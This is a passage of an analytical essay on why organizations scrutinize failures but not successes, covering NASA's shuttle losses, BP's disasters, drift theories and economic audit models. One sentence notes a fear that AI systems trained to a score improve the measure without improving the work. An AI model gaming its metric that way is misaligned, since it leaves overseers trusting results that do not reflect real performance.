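Unlike managers who never ask why a project went well, NASA's engineers did investigate the damage to the rings, and it came up repeatedly in prelaunch reviews. But reviewers compared it with damage on earlier flights that had landed safely, so they kept judging it acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers understood what was happening to the rings but never why. More reviews of this kind would probably not have caught the problem.

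Some of the history does not fit this view. Ray's objections came years before the first flight, so a run of good flights can't explain why NASA initially accepted the joint. The burn of November 1981 was the deepest anyone found on a primary ring in a field joint, the kind assembled at the launch site, so damage to those joints did not simply get worse with each success. Cost better explains the early decisions. It had been the main reason for choosing Thiokol, and officials had praised the double-ring joint as a sign of the company's attention to low cost.

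The two official reports also disagree about the joint's rating. The Columbia board wrote that NASA later lowered it back to 1R, as part of a general pattern of downgrading risks. But the Presidential Commission wrote that the rings had been Criticality 1 since December 1982. If the commission is right, NASA's paperwork described the danger correctly, and managers had become used to approving flights despite it.

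Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle's designers had planned for neither foam loss nor burned O-rings, but foam had damaged tiles on flight after flight, and NASA came to treat this as a maintenance problem. Officials used the reassuring term "in-family" for an anomaly within their experience. In October 2002 an unusually large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this loss a lower status than earlier ones from the same part of the tank, and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

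This second case is strong evidence that normalization was not limited to one group of managers, although it comes from the same agency. It also shows the limits of learning from failure. NASA made many changes after an exhaustive investigation of how it had grown used to one kind of damage, but did not recognize that it was growing used to another.

### Cutting margins and cutting costs

The Challenger disaster also inspired a theory of fine-tuning, which Starbuck and Milliken described in *Challenger* (1988). Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. Past successes make them more confident of future ones, so they keep adjusting in search of the limit. For instance, a manager who sees that an engineer's safety margin has never been needed will want to save some of its cost. In their account, these adjustments gradually lower the odds of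 success until something serious fails.

Small adjustments can add up quickly. Suppose a rocket has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on its first flight, and after each success its managers make a saving that raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. The rocket will more likely than not complete its first 44 flights without a failure. If it does, its chance of failing on the 45th is about 6.6 percent, 66 times the initial chance, even though its record is the best it has ever been. Without those savings, the chance of at least one failure would have taken about 690 flights to reach one half.

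These figures are invented, and the assumption that every success leads to a cut is pessimistic. Real managers sometimes add precautions, and people get better at their work with experience. Fine-tuning is dangerous only if the cuts outweigh the improvements.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave an explanation that relied less on what people believe. He pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The company goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes more than people will accept beyond the second, and work stops being safe at the third. Managers move work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers move it away from the second by looking for easier ways to do things. Both pressures push work toward the third boundary. Safety campaigns counter them, but Rasmussen thought that when the pressures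 were strong, work would very likely drift to the edge of what was safe.

His example was a ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987. People in different parts of the business had each made choices that saved time or money. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers reduced the ship's stability. Time pressure and a transfer to a harbor with a different berth changed how the crew docked and worked. Together these changes weakened the ship's defenses until a single act was enough to sink it, but each person could see only a small part of this and could not tell which defenses others had already weakened.

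Rasmussen also argued that no one follows rules to the letter even in well-run workplaces, which is why civil servants can cause chaos by "working to rule." So after an accident, it is easy to find someone who broke a rule. This complicates measuring drift by comparing practice with the manual, because a gap between the two may be dangerous or may be how the job gets done.

These theories overlap, but their causes differ. Snook blames the poor fit between rules written for emergencies and the ordinary days on which people use them. More money would not fix that, although it would relieve much of the pressure that concerned Rasmussen. Vaughan's process, unlike Starbuck and Milliken's, needs an anomaly for people to explain away. In Starbuck and Milliken's, a smooth record may be the strongest temptation to cut a margin. Success matters least in Rasmussen's theory, in which people drift toward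 the boundary to save money and effort, and a lack of accidents only keeps them from finding out how close it is.

The remedies differ as well. Simpler rules that suit a quiet day might reduce practical drift, and Leemann recommends that safety managers watch people work and ask their opinions before writing a procedure. At NASA, simpler rules would have done little about the burned O-rings, but a reviewer who had to judge each ring against the original design instead of the last flight might have helped more.

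### A model of the confidence trap

All of these accounts are verbal, so it is hard to tell whether their parts would produce a disaster together. *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (Bhardwaj and Akkermans, 2024) tests this with a simulation of an operator, such as an airline, and the regulator that oversees it. Bhardwaj and Akkermans blame disasters on excess cooperation, which grows out of everyday work when nothing is going wrong. Many people instead blame regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

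The documentation, *Supplement S1*, sets out five feedback loops. The first is ordinary learning. New equipment breaks down often, engineers learn from each breakdown, safety standards improve, and breakdowns become rarer. Nothing is wrong with this loop, but the other loops depend on it.

In the second loop, the regulator sees fewer breakdowns and comes to think the risk is low. Trust in the operator rises, the two cooperate more, and they let the capacity to contain a serious incident shrink. With the published settings, cooperation equals 0.625 times trust, and their target capacity equals 1 minus cooperation. The target is therefore about 0.94 at the initial trust level of 0.1 and about 0.44 at a trust level of 0.9. Perceived risk, trust and capacity each respond with a delay of one or two years.

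In the third loop, the operator itself drifts from safe practice toward higher productivity. In the fourth, industry standards change more slowly because there are fewer breakdowns to prompt a change. If breakdowns become half as frequent, the industry takes twice as long to update its standards. Old standards also become less useful as equipment and uses change. In the fifth loop, someone inside the operator goes public when conditions get bad enough, which prompts a partial review.

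In the model, the danger depends on the gap between actual and ideal conditions, which is 1 minus the product of the operator's safety level and the level of industry standards. If both are 0.7, the gap is 0.51. The likelihood of a disastrous event follows the gap with a two-year delay, and a disaster occurs once that likelihood exceeds the remaining capacity to contain it.

In the main simulation, which covers ten years, a whistleblower speaks out around month 52, to little effect. The disaster comes around month 63. Perceived risk then jumps, the industry reexamines its practices and safety improves sharply. The urge to reexamine fades within about 30 months, and safety eventually begins to decline again.

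In the third loop, the operator drifts faster when it has more productivity to gain. Breakdowns lower productivity, so with the published settings the drift is slower when breakdowns are rare. In this model, success does harm mainly through the regulator's trust and the freezing of standards, and hardly at all by making the operator complacent. This is closer to Rasmussen's pressure for efficiency than to the popular idea that success makes companies lazy.

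To see which policies might help, Bhardwaj and Akkermans varied the settings. Raising or lowering any of the 12 most influential ones by 10 percent changed the timing or size of the disaster but never prevented it. Starting with perfect safety only delayed it. Reducing the normal level of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.3 or less prevented a disaster for the full ten years. Making whistleblowers much quicker to speak also prevented one, although this took six rounds of whistleblowing in a decade. Doubling the effect of technical safety standards narrowly worked, with capacity at 0.45 and the likelihood of a disaster at 0.43 at the end of the ten years.

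The simulation is a weak test of the theory because its builders chose the settings to reproduce a known disaster, the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261. The plane fell into the Pacific off California in January 2000 with 88 people on board. The NTSB found that a part in the tail had worn out for lack of lubrication. The contributing causes it listed included the airline's longer interval between lubrications and the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of that interval. *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* cites a 1999 local newspaper story headlined "FAA Inspectors: Alaska gets special treatment."

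The crash illustrates excess cooperation well, but because the model was tuned to match it, the match can't count as a success for the model. *Supplement S1* notes that other settings can produce very different behavior. A better test would fix the settings using one case and then predict others, including operators that never had a disaster. It would also need a way to measure trust and cooperation, which the model puts on a scale from 0 to 1. Until then, the simulation shows that the story is coherent and that disaster can follow when a regulator and an operator both act reasonably, but not how often this happens.

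The model also doesn't include chance. In it, a disaster occurs as soon as one quantity passes another, whereas a real airline with a worn part might be lucky for years. Such luck would probably make the trap worse, because trust would have longer to build.

A later working paper, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Can We Stop Giants From Failing Us?*, applies the idea to Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had designed and certified the flight-control system at the center of both crashes, and had modified it over time without oversight from the regulator. The working paper adds that executives also take more risks if they expect the government to rescue a company that is too big to fail. Unlike executives in a confidence trap, who believe the risk is small, these executives may know that it is large.

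### Low injury rates and large explosions

In the oil industry, the good results that encouraged people were often low injury rates. Companies measure injuries per hour worked, and most of these injuries come from things like falls, cuts and strains. The rate is useful for tracking such injuries, but explosions are so rare that a plant's defenses against them can get worse for years without an explosion or any change in the injury rate.

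On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The tower's level gauge had shown the liquid falling while it was rising. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2007 that the site's low personal injury rate was not a true measure of its process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. An independent panel under former Secretary of State James Baker, which examined all five of BP's U.S. refineries, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

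Most of the refinery's startups of the same tower in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures or liquid levels, but because they ended without harm, BP did not investigate them as near misses. The safety board also counted eight earlier incidents at the site that resembled the one in 2005. Three were not reported, and BP investigated only two.

But success had not made everyone at Texas City complacent. Three workers had died in accidents there in 2004, and a consultant's survey early in 2005 found that many workers feared a catastrophe. Executives far from the refinery, who saw the injury rate but not the equipment, seem to have been the most confident. Budget cuts had also left the site short of maintenance and training for years, so the pressure for efficiency that Rasmussen described explains at least as much as the misleading injury rate does.

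The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010. Eleven workers died, and the well released about four million barrels of oil. Executives from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That afternoon and evening, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. Pressure built up in the drill pipe when there should have been none. The presidential commission on the spill concluded in 2011 that the test had clearly shown a leak, and that the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig had convinced themselves that the test had succeeded.

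The evidence that the safety record led to this is weaker than at Texas City. The commission put much of the blame on poor communication, weak procedures and decisions that saved time without enough thought about the added risk. Nobody has shown that the people who misread the test were thinking about the rig's seven good years.

The record may have affected what the visiting executives paid attention to. In *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that they spent their tour on hazards such as slips and falls, the kind the injury rate measures. They had enough drilling experience to ask hard questions about the pressure test, but when one asked how it had gone, he got a thumbs-up and asked nothing more.

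## The view that checking failures first is a sound use of attention

An executive touring an oil rig can't ask hard questions about everything, and neither can an auditor or a safety inspector. Economists who study monitoring therefore ask which results a manager should investigate when each investigation takes time and money. In several of their models, the manager should investigate failures and let apparent successes pass, which is the habit that psychologists and safety researchers criticize.

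### An employer who can't see effort

Economists usually describe the problem in terms of a principal, such as an employer, who wants something done, and an agent, such as an employee, who does it. The employee chooses how much effort to make and finds effort unpleasant. The employer sees only the output, which also depends on luck. According to *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020), the general lesson of this research is that the employer should reward results that indicate high effort.

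In Dye's (1986) *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, the employer can also pay, after seeing the output, to find out more about what the employee did. The employer may use any policy, including random checks. Dye showed that in a variety of settings the best policy is to investigate whenever output falls below a cutoff and never otherwise.

Suppose careful work fails 10 percent of the time and careless work 40 percent, and being careless saves an employee effort worth $300. An investigation always reveals which kind of work it was, and a careless employee then loses a $1,000 bonus. If the employer investigates every failure, careless employees lose $400 on average, which is more than the $300 they save. Once everyone is careful, only 100 of every 1,000 tasks fail, so the employer needs 100 investigations. Catching careless work equally often would take 400 investigations if the employer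 checked tasks at random, and 600 if it checked only successes.

The employer could avoid even those 100 investigations by taking the bonus from everyone whose work failed. But careful employees would then lose $1,000 one time in ten through bad luck, and would want higher pay to accept that risk. So in this setting, investigating failures protects people from being judged by their results.

In *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, Kim and Suh (1992) let the employer choose how much to spend on an investigation, with each extra dollar revealing less than the one before. The best amount to spend falls as the observed outcome improves, so a mild disappointment might deserve a phone call and a disaster a full inquiry. This seems closer to what sensible managers do than using a single cutoff to decide whether to investigate.

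In the example, though, the employer investigates to keep employees careful. Every employee is careful, so all 100 investigations clear the employee, and the employer knew in advance that they would. Georgiadis and Szentes point out that in their own model, too, the employer can work out how much effort the employee will make but still has to commit to gathering information. Dye's result doesn't settle what an organization should do if it wants to learn how its results came about, for instance because nobody knows which methods are sound.

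### Lenders, insurers and bad years

A related group of models, known as costly state verification, concerns results that only one side can see. In Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), a firm knows what its project earned, but an outside investor must pay for an audit to find out. Townsend wanted to explain why so many firms borrow at a fixed rate when it might seem better for investors to share in good and bad years.

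If the payment in an unchecked year depended on the firm's word, the firm would report whatever result required the smallest payment. The payment must therefore be the same in every unchecked year. Suppose it is $60,000. A firm that earned $70,000 and one that earned $190,000 both pay that amount, so the investor has no reason to care how much the firm earned. A firm that earned $30,000 can't pay, so it defaults and the investor looks at the books. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract always confines audits to the lowest returns. An insurance deductible works the same way, since policyholders absorb small losses and the insurer examines only the large ones.

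Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig also found in 1985 that ordinary debt was the best contract in a model of this kind. *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, a set of lecture notes, adds that in Townsend's model debt keeps monitoring costs low but is not efficient after the fact, because once a firm has defaulted, both sides might prefer to skip the expensive audit. But if borrowers expected investors to skip it, they would have good reason to say they couldn't pay even when they could.

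Townsend also found that random audits can do better than checking every reported bad year, which is a serious weakness in the result. For example, a borrower might earn $200,000 in a good year and owe $100,000 of it, but owe only $20,000 after a bad year. A borrower who falsely reports a bad year keeps $180,000 if unchecked and nothing if checked. If the investor checks half of all reported bad years, a liar keeps $90,000 on average, less than the $100,000 an honest borrower keeps. The investor can therefore skip half the audits. Townsend noted that the timing of government bank audits is somewhat random, and that companies monitor their own divisions partly at random.

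This is a weaker argument for examining successes than it sounds. Townsend's random scheme only makes checks on bad years less frequent, and he guessed that the chance of an audit should never rise with the firm's return and perhaps should be zero for the highest returns.

A better argument for examining successes comes from a remark he made about shareholders. A lender can ignore a good year because its payment is fixed, but outside shareholders own part of the profit and so have to verify the firm's reported earnings. Most organizations are like shareholders in their own departments. Barings owned all the profits and losses of its Singapore office, so it had much more reason to check a good year there than a lender would have had.

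### What the decision maker knew

The psychologists' experiments and the economists' models seem contradictory because they describe nearly opposite situations. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant facts by who has them. Actor information is known only to the person who made the decision, judge information only to the person evaluating it, and joint information to both. In their heart-surgery case, all the information about the odds was joint, so the outcome could add nothing. In Dye's model, the most important fact, how hard the employee worked, is actor information. The employer has to infer it, and output is the cheapest clue.

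Real cases are often in between. In a 1981 experiment by Terence Mitchell and Laura Kalb, nurses read about a colleague who had made a mistake such as leaving a bed railing down. Learning that the patient had fallen out of bed changed their view of how likely a fall had been. This could be hindsight, but Baron and Hershey point out that the nurse on duty would have known whether the patient was alert or had been sleeping badly, and the fall is some evidence of the patient's condition.

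They also consider it proper to use outcomes to learn the odds for next time. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns how many are red, but drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing each card teaches nothing, because the odds are already known. A new surgical technique is like the unfamiliar deck, so its early results deserve attention even if every decision to use it was reasonable.

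In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron applied this reasoning to their own field, criticizing research that showed people judging by outcomes and called this a bias without establishing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions tend to end badly, a decision that ended badly was probably bad. Both sides have a point. In the example of the thousand projects, a failed project was much more likely than average to have had a flawed process, but most failed projects had sound ones.

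A bad result is a reasonable guide to what to investigate, but it deserves much less weight by the end of the investigation, when the reviewer should know most of what the decision maker knew. An organization could follow Dye in choosing its cases and still give the result too much weight when it decides them, as people did in the heart-surgery experiment.

Baron and Hershey thought that judging by outcomes is most useful when decision makers have reason to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. This doesn't hold when decision makers can also falsify the outcome, as Leeson could.

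### How much a clean record proves

Economists can also defend leaving a team alone because it has done well for a long time. The strength of this defense depends on the length of the record, and there is a simple way to work it out.

If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often rule out a failure rate if it would produce n straight successes less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out this way is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

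| Successes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before it lost Challenger. From that record alone, it could rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if the managers were, so the flights were weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. Supporting the managers' figure from experience would have taken about 300,000 successful flights.

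The 12 percent figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. Few people would conclude from 24 successes that the true failure rate was that high, and engineers usually have other evidence, such as tests of individual parts. But anyone who cites the record as a reason to stop checking should consider the upper limit, because a failure rate that high could still produce the same record.

Even this modest conclusion holds only if the process hasn't changed, so it doesn't apply to a team that has been dropping precautions. The attempts must also be independent. If a bank makes 1,000 loans during a boom and none has defaulted, its record is closer to one observation than to 1,000, because a single recession could cause many of the loans to default together. The shuttle's flights in warm weather provided little evidence about how it would perform in a cold launch.

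The count also depends on people noticing failures. If the usual checks catch only a quarter of faulty work, 24 clean results are compatible with a fault rate of about 47 percent, four times the figure in the table.

People may overlook all this partly because they misjudge luck. *Learning in a noisy world* reports two pilot studies in which people were more inclined to attribute a failure to bad luck than a success to good luck. Participants also found the same material more informative about how to communicate well, and felt surer of what they had learned, when told that it had led to success. This is backward when most attempts succeed, as in the thousand projects.

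### Excusing good performers from inspection

Governments use a version of failure-first checking in their inspection rules. The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. To qualify, a workplace generally needs injury and illness rates below its industry's average. OSHA takes accepted workplaces off its list for routine scheduled inspections but still responds to complaints, deaths and serious accidents there.

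Before OSHA accepts a site with a good injury rate, a team also visits, reads its records and interviews workers. OSHA then reevaluates top-tier sites every three to five years. The agency therefore scrutinizes a success thoroughly at the start and relaxes afterward. This is much easier to defend than relaxing because of the injury rate alone, especially since BP's Texas City refinery showed that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

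The weak point is the period between evaluations. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that OSHA had not properly assessed whether the program was working and had let some sites stay in it after workers died there. A rule of checking failures first should at least lead to a response to failures like these deaths.

Inspection relief also removes information. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, distinguishes a clean audit from an audit that never took place. Both leave a record without violations, but only the clean audit is evidence about the firm. In Lukyanov's model, the firm doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to do many audits. Each period without an audit is evidence that the inspector doesn't, and after enough of them a firm that was tempted to break the rules will break them.

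This can happen quickly. Suppose a working inspector audits 30 percent of the time and a constrained one 5 percent, and the firm initially sees a 20 percent chance that its inspector is constrained. After ten periods without an audit, the firm would put that chance at about 84 percent. Its estimate of the risk of an audit in the next period would have fallen from 25 percent to 9 percent, even if the inspector were trying as hard as ever. One clean audit would raise that estimate sharply.

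Lukyanov proves that a long enough silence has this effect under particular conditions, but doesn't show that it usually happens. The silence required can be very long if the firm cares a lot about the future. A site in OSHA's program doesn't have to infer from silence that routine inspections have stopped, because OSHA has told it so. But most departments with good results have no such agreement and simply notice that nobody comes to inspect them.

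### When flawed work looks better than sound work

All of the arguments for checking failures first depend on flawed work failing more often than sound work. If b is the share of work that is flawed, f the chance that flawed work fails, and s the chance that sound work fails, then the flawed share of failures is bf / (bf + (1 − b)s). This is greater than b, the share that random checking would find, only if f is greater than s. The ratio of f to s measures how much the rule helps. The ratio was 4 in the example of careful and careless employees, which is why random checking took four times as many investigations.

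Checking failures first is worse than checking at random if flawed reports are less likely to fail than sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sales reports are inflated, and 20 percent of honest reports miss the sales target but only 1 percent of inflated ones do. A company that investigated every miss would check 181 reports and find one that was inflated. The other 99 inflated reports would be among the 819 that met the target.

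Dye's employee can't fake the output, so the condition holds there. It is most likely to fail where people can improve the measure without improving the work. Some researchers fear that training AI systems to a score has this effect.

In models where people can exaggerate, audits focus on the opposite end, the claims that pay the most. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider an agency that pays people according to what they claim about themselves. Their example is Supplemental Security Income, a U.S. program that pays cash only to people who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and people then decide whether to lie. Under the policies they derive, the agency never audits the lowest-paying claims. Above a cutoff, the chance of an audit is the payment minus the fixed amount a liar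 can still expect to gain, divided by the penalty for lying.

Suppose claims pay $100, $200 or $300 and the penalty for lying is $400. The agency never audits $100 claims, but it audits slightly more than 25 percent of $200 claims and slightly more than 50 percent of $300 claims. A false claim for $200 or $300 then yields just under $100 on average, so someone entitled to $100 does slightly better by being honest. When audits are expensive, the agency may do better to audit less and tolerate some lying by people entitled to small amounts.

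*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies problems like that of a company with money for one new project and five managers who want it, each of whom knows how valuable their own project would be. The best procedure names a favored manager and a threshold. If the other four all report values below the threshold, the favored manager gets the money and nobody is checked. Otherwise the company checks only the manager who reported the highest value, who gets the money if the report is true, so it never spends anything on checking the losers.

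These results are consistent with Townsend's. His borrowers gain by pretending to have had a bad year, so the investor checks bad years. The managers and benefit claimants gain by looking like strong candidates, so the company and the agency check the strongest claims. In each case, the audits target the reports that people would gain from faking. Most employees want their results to look good, which favors checking good results wherever employees have some control over the figures.

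Checking failures first can be reasonable for each person doing it and still encourage fraud. Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, model investors who see a firm's public report and can pay to investigate further. An investigation is worth paying for when it might change the decision. Suppose that without any fraud, 90 percent of good firms and 10 percent of bad ones would issue a favorable report. In a boom, when investors think 90 percent of firms are good, a favorable report raises the chance that a firm is good to almost 99 percent, so they invest without investigating. An unfavorable report lowers the chance to 50 percent, and an investigation might rescue a good investment. In a slump, when investors think only 30 percent of firms are good, an unfavorable report is enough for them to decide against investing, and the favorable reports need checking.

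Bad firms can exploit this. If every bad firm in the boom inflated its report, a firm with a favorable report would still have about an 89 percent chance of being good, so investors might well keep investing without checking. They would lose money on the frauds, but not enough to justify investigating every firm. Povel and colleagues use their model to explain why fraud peaks toward the end of a boom and is discovered in the bust. Time's *Optimistic investors make really poor sleuths* quotes their explanation that a favorable report merely confirms what optimistic investors already believe.

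Later evidence fits this account, with one qualification. Tracy Yue Wang, Winton and Xiaoyun Yu studied U.S. firms that filed to sell shares to the public between 1995 and 2005. According to the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*, they did not find that excessive optimism inevitably leads to fraud. Winton explained that firms have no need to lie when investors are optimistic enough, and that many went public in the late 1990s without any revenue. The risk of fraud seems greatest when investors still insist on good news but are confident enough not to check it.

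### Results that are too good

Very good results can also be a warning when nobody is lying. Suppose a bank has 1,000 careful trading desks, which make £1 million a year on average, and 1,000 reckless ones, which break even on average. If results follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of £1 million for careful desks and £3 million for reckless ones, a typical year looks like this.

| Result for the year | Careful desks | Reckless desks | Share reckless |
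|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than £1 million | 23 | 369 | 94% |
| Profit of up to £2 million | 683 | 248 | 27% |
| Profit of more than £4 million | 1 | 91 | 99% |

Checking the big losses works well here. But the biggest profits are an even surer sign of recklessness, and a bank that investigated only losses would probably give those 91 desks a bonus. The bank can most safely leave alone the desks with modest profits.

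The organization theorist James March made a similar point in 1991. He showed that when very many firms compete, the one whose results vary most is likely to win, whatever its average (Liu and Tsay, 2023, *A normative theory of luck*). In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu added a second mechanism, in which early success leads to more success. A song that happens to catch on gets more airplay, which brings more listeners. If songs differ more in how strongly this process boosts them than in how good they are, the biggest hits will mostly be the songs it boosts most. In Denrell's summary, extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics, so the highest performers don't have the highest expected skill.

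Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts on the main U.S. singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40th to 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single. A record company that signed only the biggest stars would have been paying partly for temporary luck.

That finding is about forecasting, and a musician who succeeds by luck has done nothing wrong. It also doesn't show that the very top results are always the ones to suspect. When Liu and Tsay surveyed academics about which papers had made the most impact, the misleading citation counts were in the middle of the range, where moderately high counts sometimes went with less impact. The trading desk example also depends on its assumptions. If the reckless desks' results varied no more than the careful ones',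 high profits would be a good sign again.

A manager needs some idea of what the work could plausibly produce before deciding which results to check. Barings' managers thought Leeson's arbitrage was low-risk, so its very high profits should have prompted an investigation. Under a rule of checking only poor results, those profits would have passed.

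## The view that the pattern is overstated

Some researchers doubt that organizations examine failures closely and leave successes alone. They point out that many failures get no scrutiny either, that a common statistical method can appear to show learning from failure where there is none, and that stories of gradual drift come mostly from organizations that later had an accident. Each objection has some force, but the evidence about ignored failures supports the pattern about as much as it undermines it.

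### Failures that nobody examines

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, report on 239 hours spent watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals. They chose eight of the nine for their reputation for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals may well do worse. They counted 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a colonoscopy she should not have had. The other 166 were what they called problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing, broken or late, or something was in the way.

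In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got fresh beds, but whoever supplied the linen never heard about the shortage, and the other unit may have run short too. Nurses told someone about the cause in only 7 percent of cases, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted something as small as a phone call. In one such call, a cancer nurse began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble, then told the manager of another unit that a new colleague had wrongly left a specialized bed behind.

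The nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. But the hospitals valued people who coped on their own, and kept staffing so tight that nurses had little time to do anything else. Most of the nurses interviewed believed their manager expected them to work through disruptions by themselves. Coping with these failures took an average of 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift.

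A skeptic can fairly say that these hospitals were not investigating their bad results, but their managers mostly didn't see any. Patients had their linen and medicine by the end of the shift, so the failure looked like a success and, like most apparent successes, wasn't investigated. The hospital study therefore narrows the claim about failures without overturning it. Organizations investigate the failures that their staff can't work around, which are a small and unusual share of the total.

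Fear of blame hides other failures. Amy Edmondson wrote in 2011 that when she asked executives how many of their organizations' failures truly deserved blame, they usually said perhaps 2 to 5 percent. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90 percent. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) quotes her conclusion that many failures therefore go unreported and their lessons are lost. The percentages are executives' guesses in conversation, so the exact figures mean little, but even a much smaller gap would give employees a good reason not to report failures.

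Concealment makes failure-first checking less effective, but it barely strengthens the case for checking successes. In the example of the thousand projects, suppose that teams hide half of the 28 failures, regardless of whether their process was flawed. An organization that investigates every failure it knows about will now find about five flawed processes instead of ten. The 14 hidden failures join the 972 real successes, which raises the flawed share of apparent successes only from 9.3 to 9.6 percent, so reviewing them would be hardly more productive than before. The organization would probably gain more by making it safe to report a failure.

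### Whether failure teaches more than success

Some of the strongest statistical evidence that organizations treat failures and successes differently comes from *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), which compared what organizations learned from successful and failed orbital launches. The study reviewed more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, an organization retained 89 percent of what it had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent for a success. They found little significant learning from success, though they allowed that it might occur in other industries.

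Their explanation is closely related to scrutiny. They contrast the huge investigation into the loss of Columbia with NASA's mild response to a foam strike a few months earlier on a flight that landed safely.

Bennett and Snyder doubt the method behind findings like these. Researchers take a chronological list of attempts and count the successes and failures before each one. They then fit an equation that predicts the chance of failure from those two totals. If more past failures go with a lower chance of failing now, the organization seems to have learned from failure. Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among their examples of this approach.

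They tested the method on random numbers, generating 1,000 attempts that each had a 1 percent chance of failing regardless of what had happened before, so no learning was possible. With this method, past failures still appeared to make another failure less likely, and past successes appeared to make a failure more likely. Both results were statistically significant.

### How random numbers appear to learn

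In one of these random data sets, the first failure came on the eleventh attempt. None of the first 11 attempts had any earlier failures, so they differ only in the number of earlier successes, which rises from 0 for the first attempt to 10 for the eleventh. Because the only failure has the most earlier successes, a straight line fitted to the 11 points slopes upward, as if successes made failure more likely.

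The same thing happens in the next stretch, from the twelfth attempt through the second failure. Every attempt in it has one earlier failure, and again the attempt that fails has the most earlier successes. It must come last, because a failure ends the stretch. Only the final stretch can differ, because the data may run out before another failure occurs, in which case its line is flat.

In a simplified version of the method, the overall slope is a weighted average of the slopes of all the stretches. One of those slopes is zero and the rest are positive, so the average is positive, and past successes will appear to raise the chance of failure regardless of the data. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect.

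This makes past failures appear beneficial. The true chance of failure stays at 1 percent, but an equation that adds a little risk for every success would predict more and more failures over time. The only other number in the equation is the total of past failures, so that has to bring the prediction back down. In the data set with the failure on the eleventh attempt, each success seemed to add 0.014 percentage points to the risk and each failure to remove about 3.1 points. A researcher who didn't know the numbers were random would have reported strong learning from failure.

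The method also makes such results look more certain than they are. Ordinary significance tests assume that the effect of a chance event eventually fades, but in a running total it never does. In the random data, 5 percent of results should have passed the test by chance, but closer to half did.

Bennett and Snyder then studied real liver transplants in the United States, counting an operation as a failure if the patient died that day or the next. They first used the running totals on 41,704 operations at 99 transplant centers and found what looked like strong learning from failure. When they replaced the real deaths with randomly assigned ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

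Their corrected test leaves out the total number of successes and uses only the most recent attempts. In simulated data, it showed no learning on average when there was none, and an effect of one percentage point when each recent failure lowered the next risk by that amount. They then applied it to about 111,600 transplants from 1989 to 2011. If one patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same center was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die too, on a base of roughly 1 percent. Deaths further back generally made no difference. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

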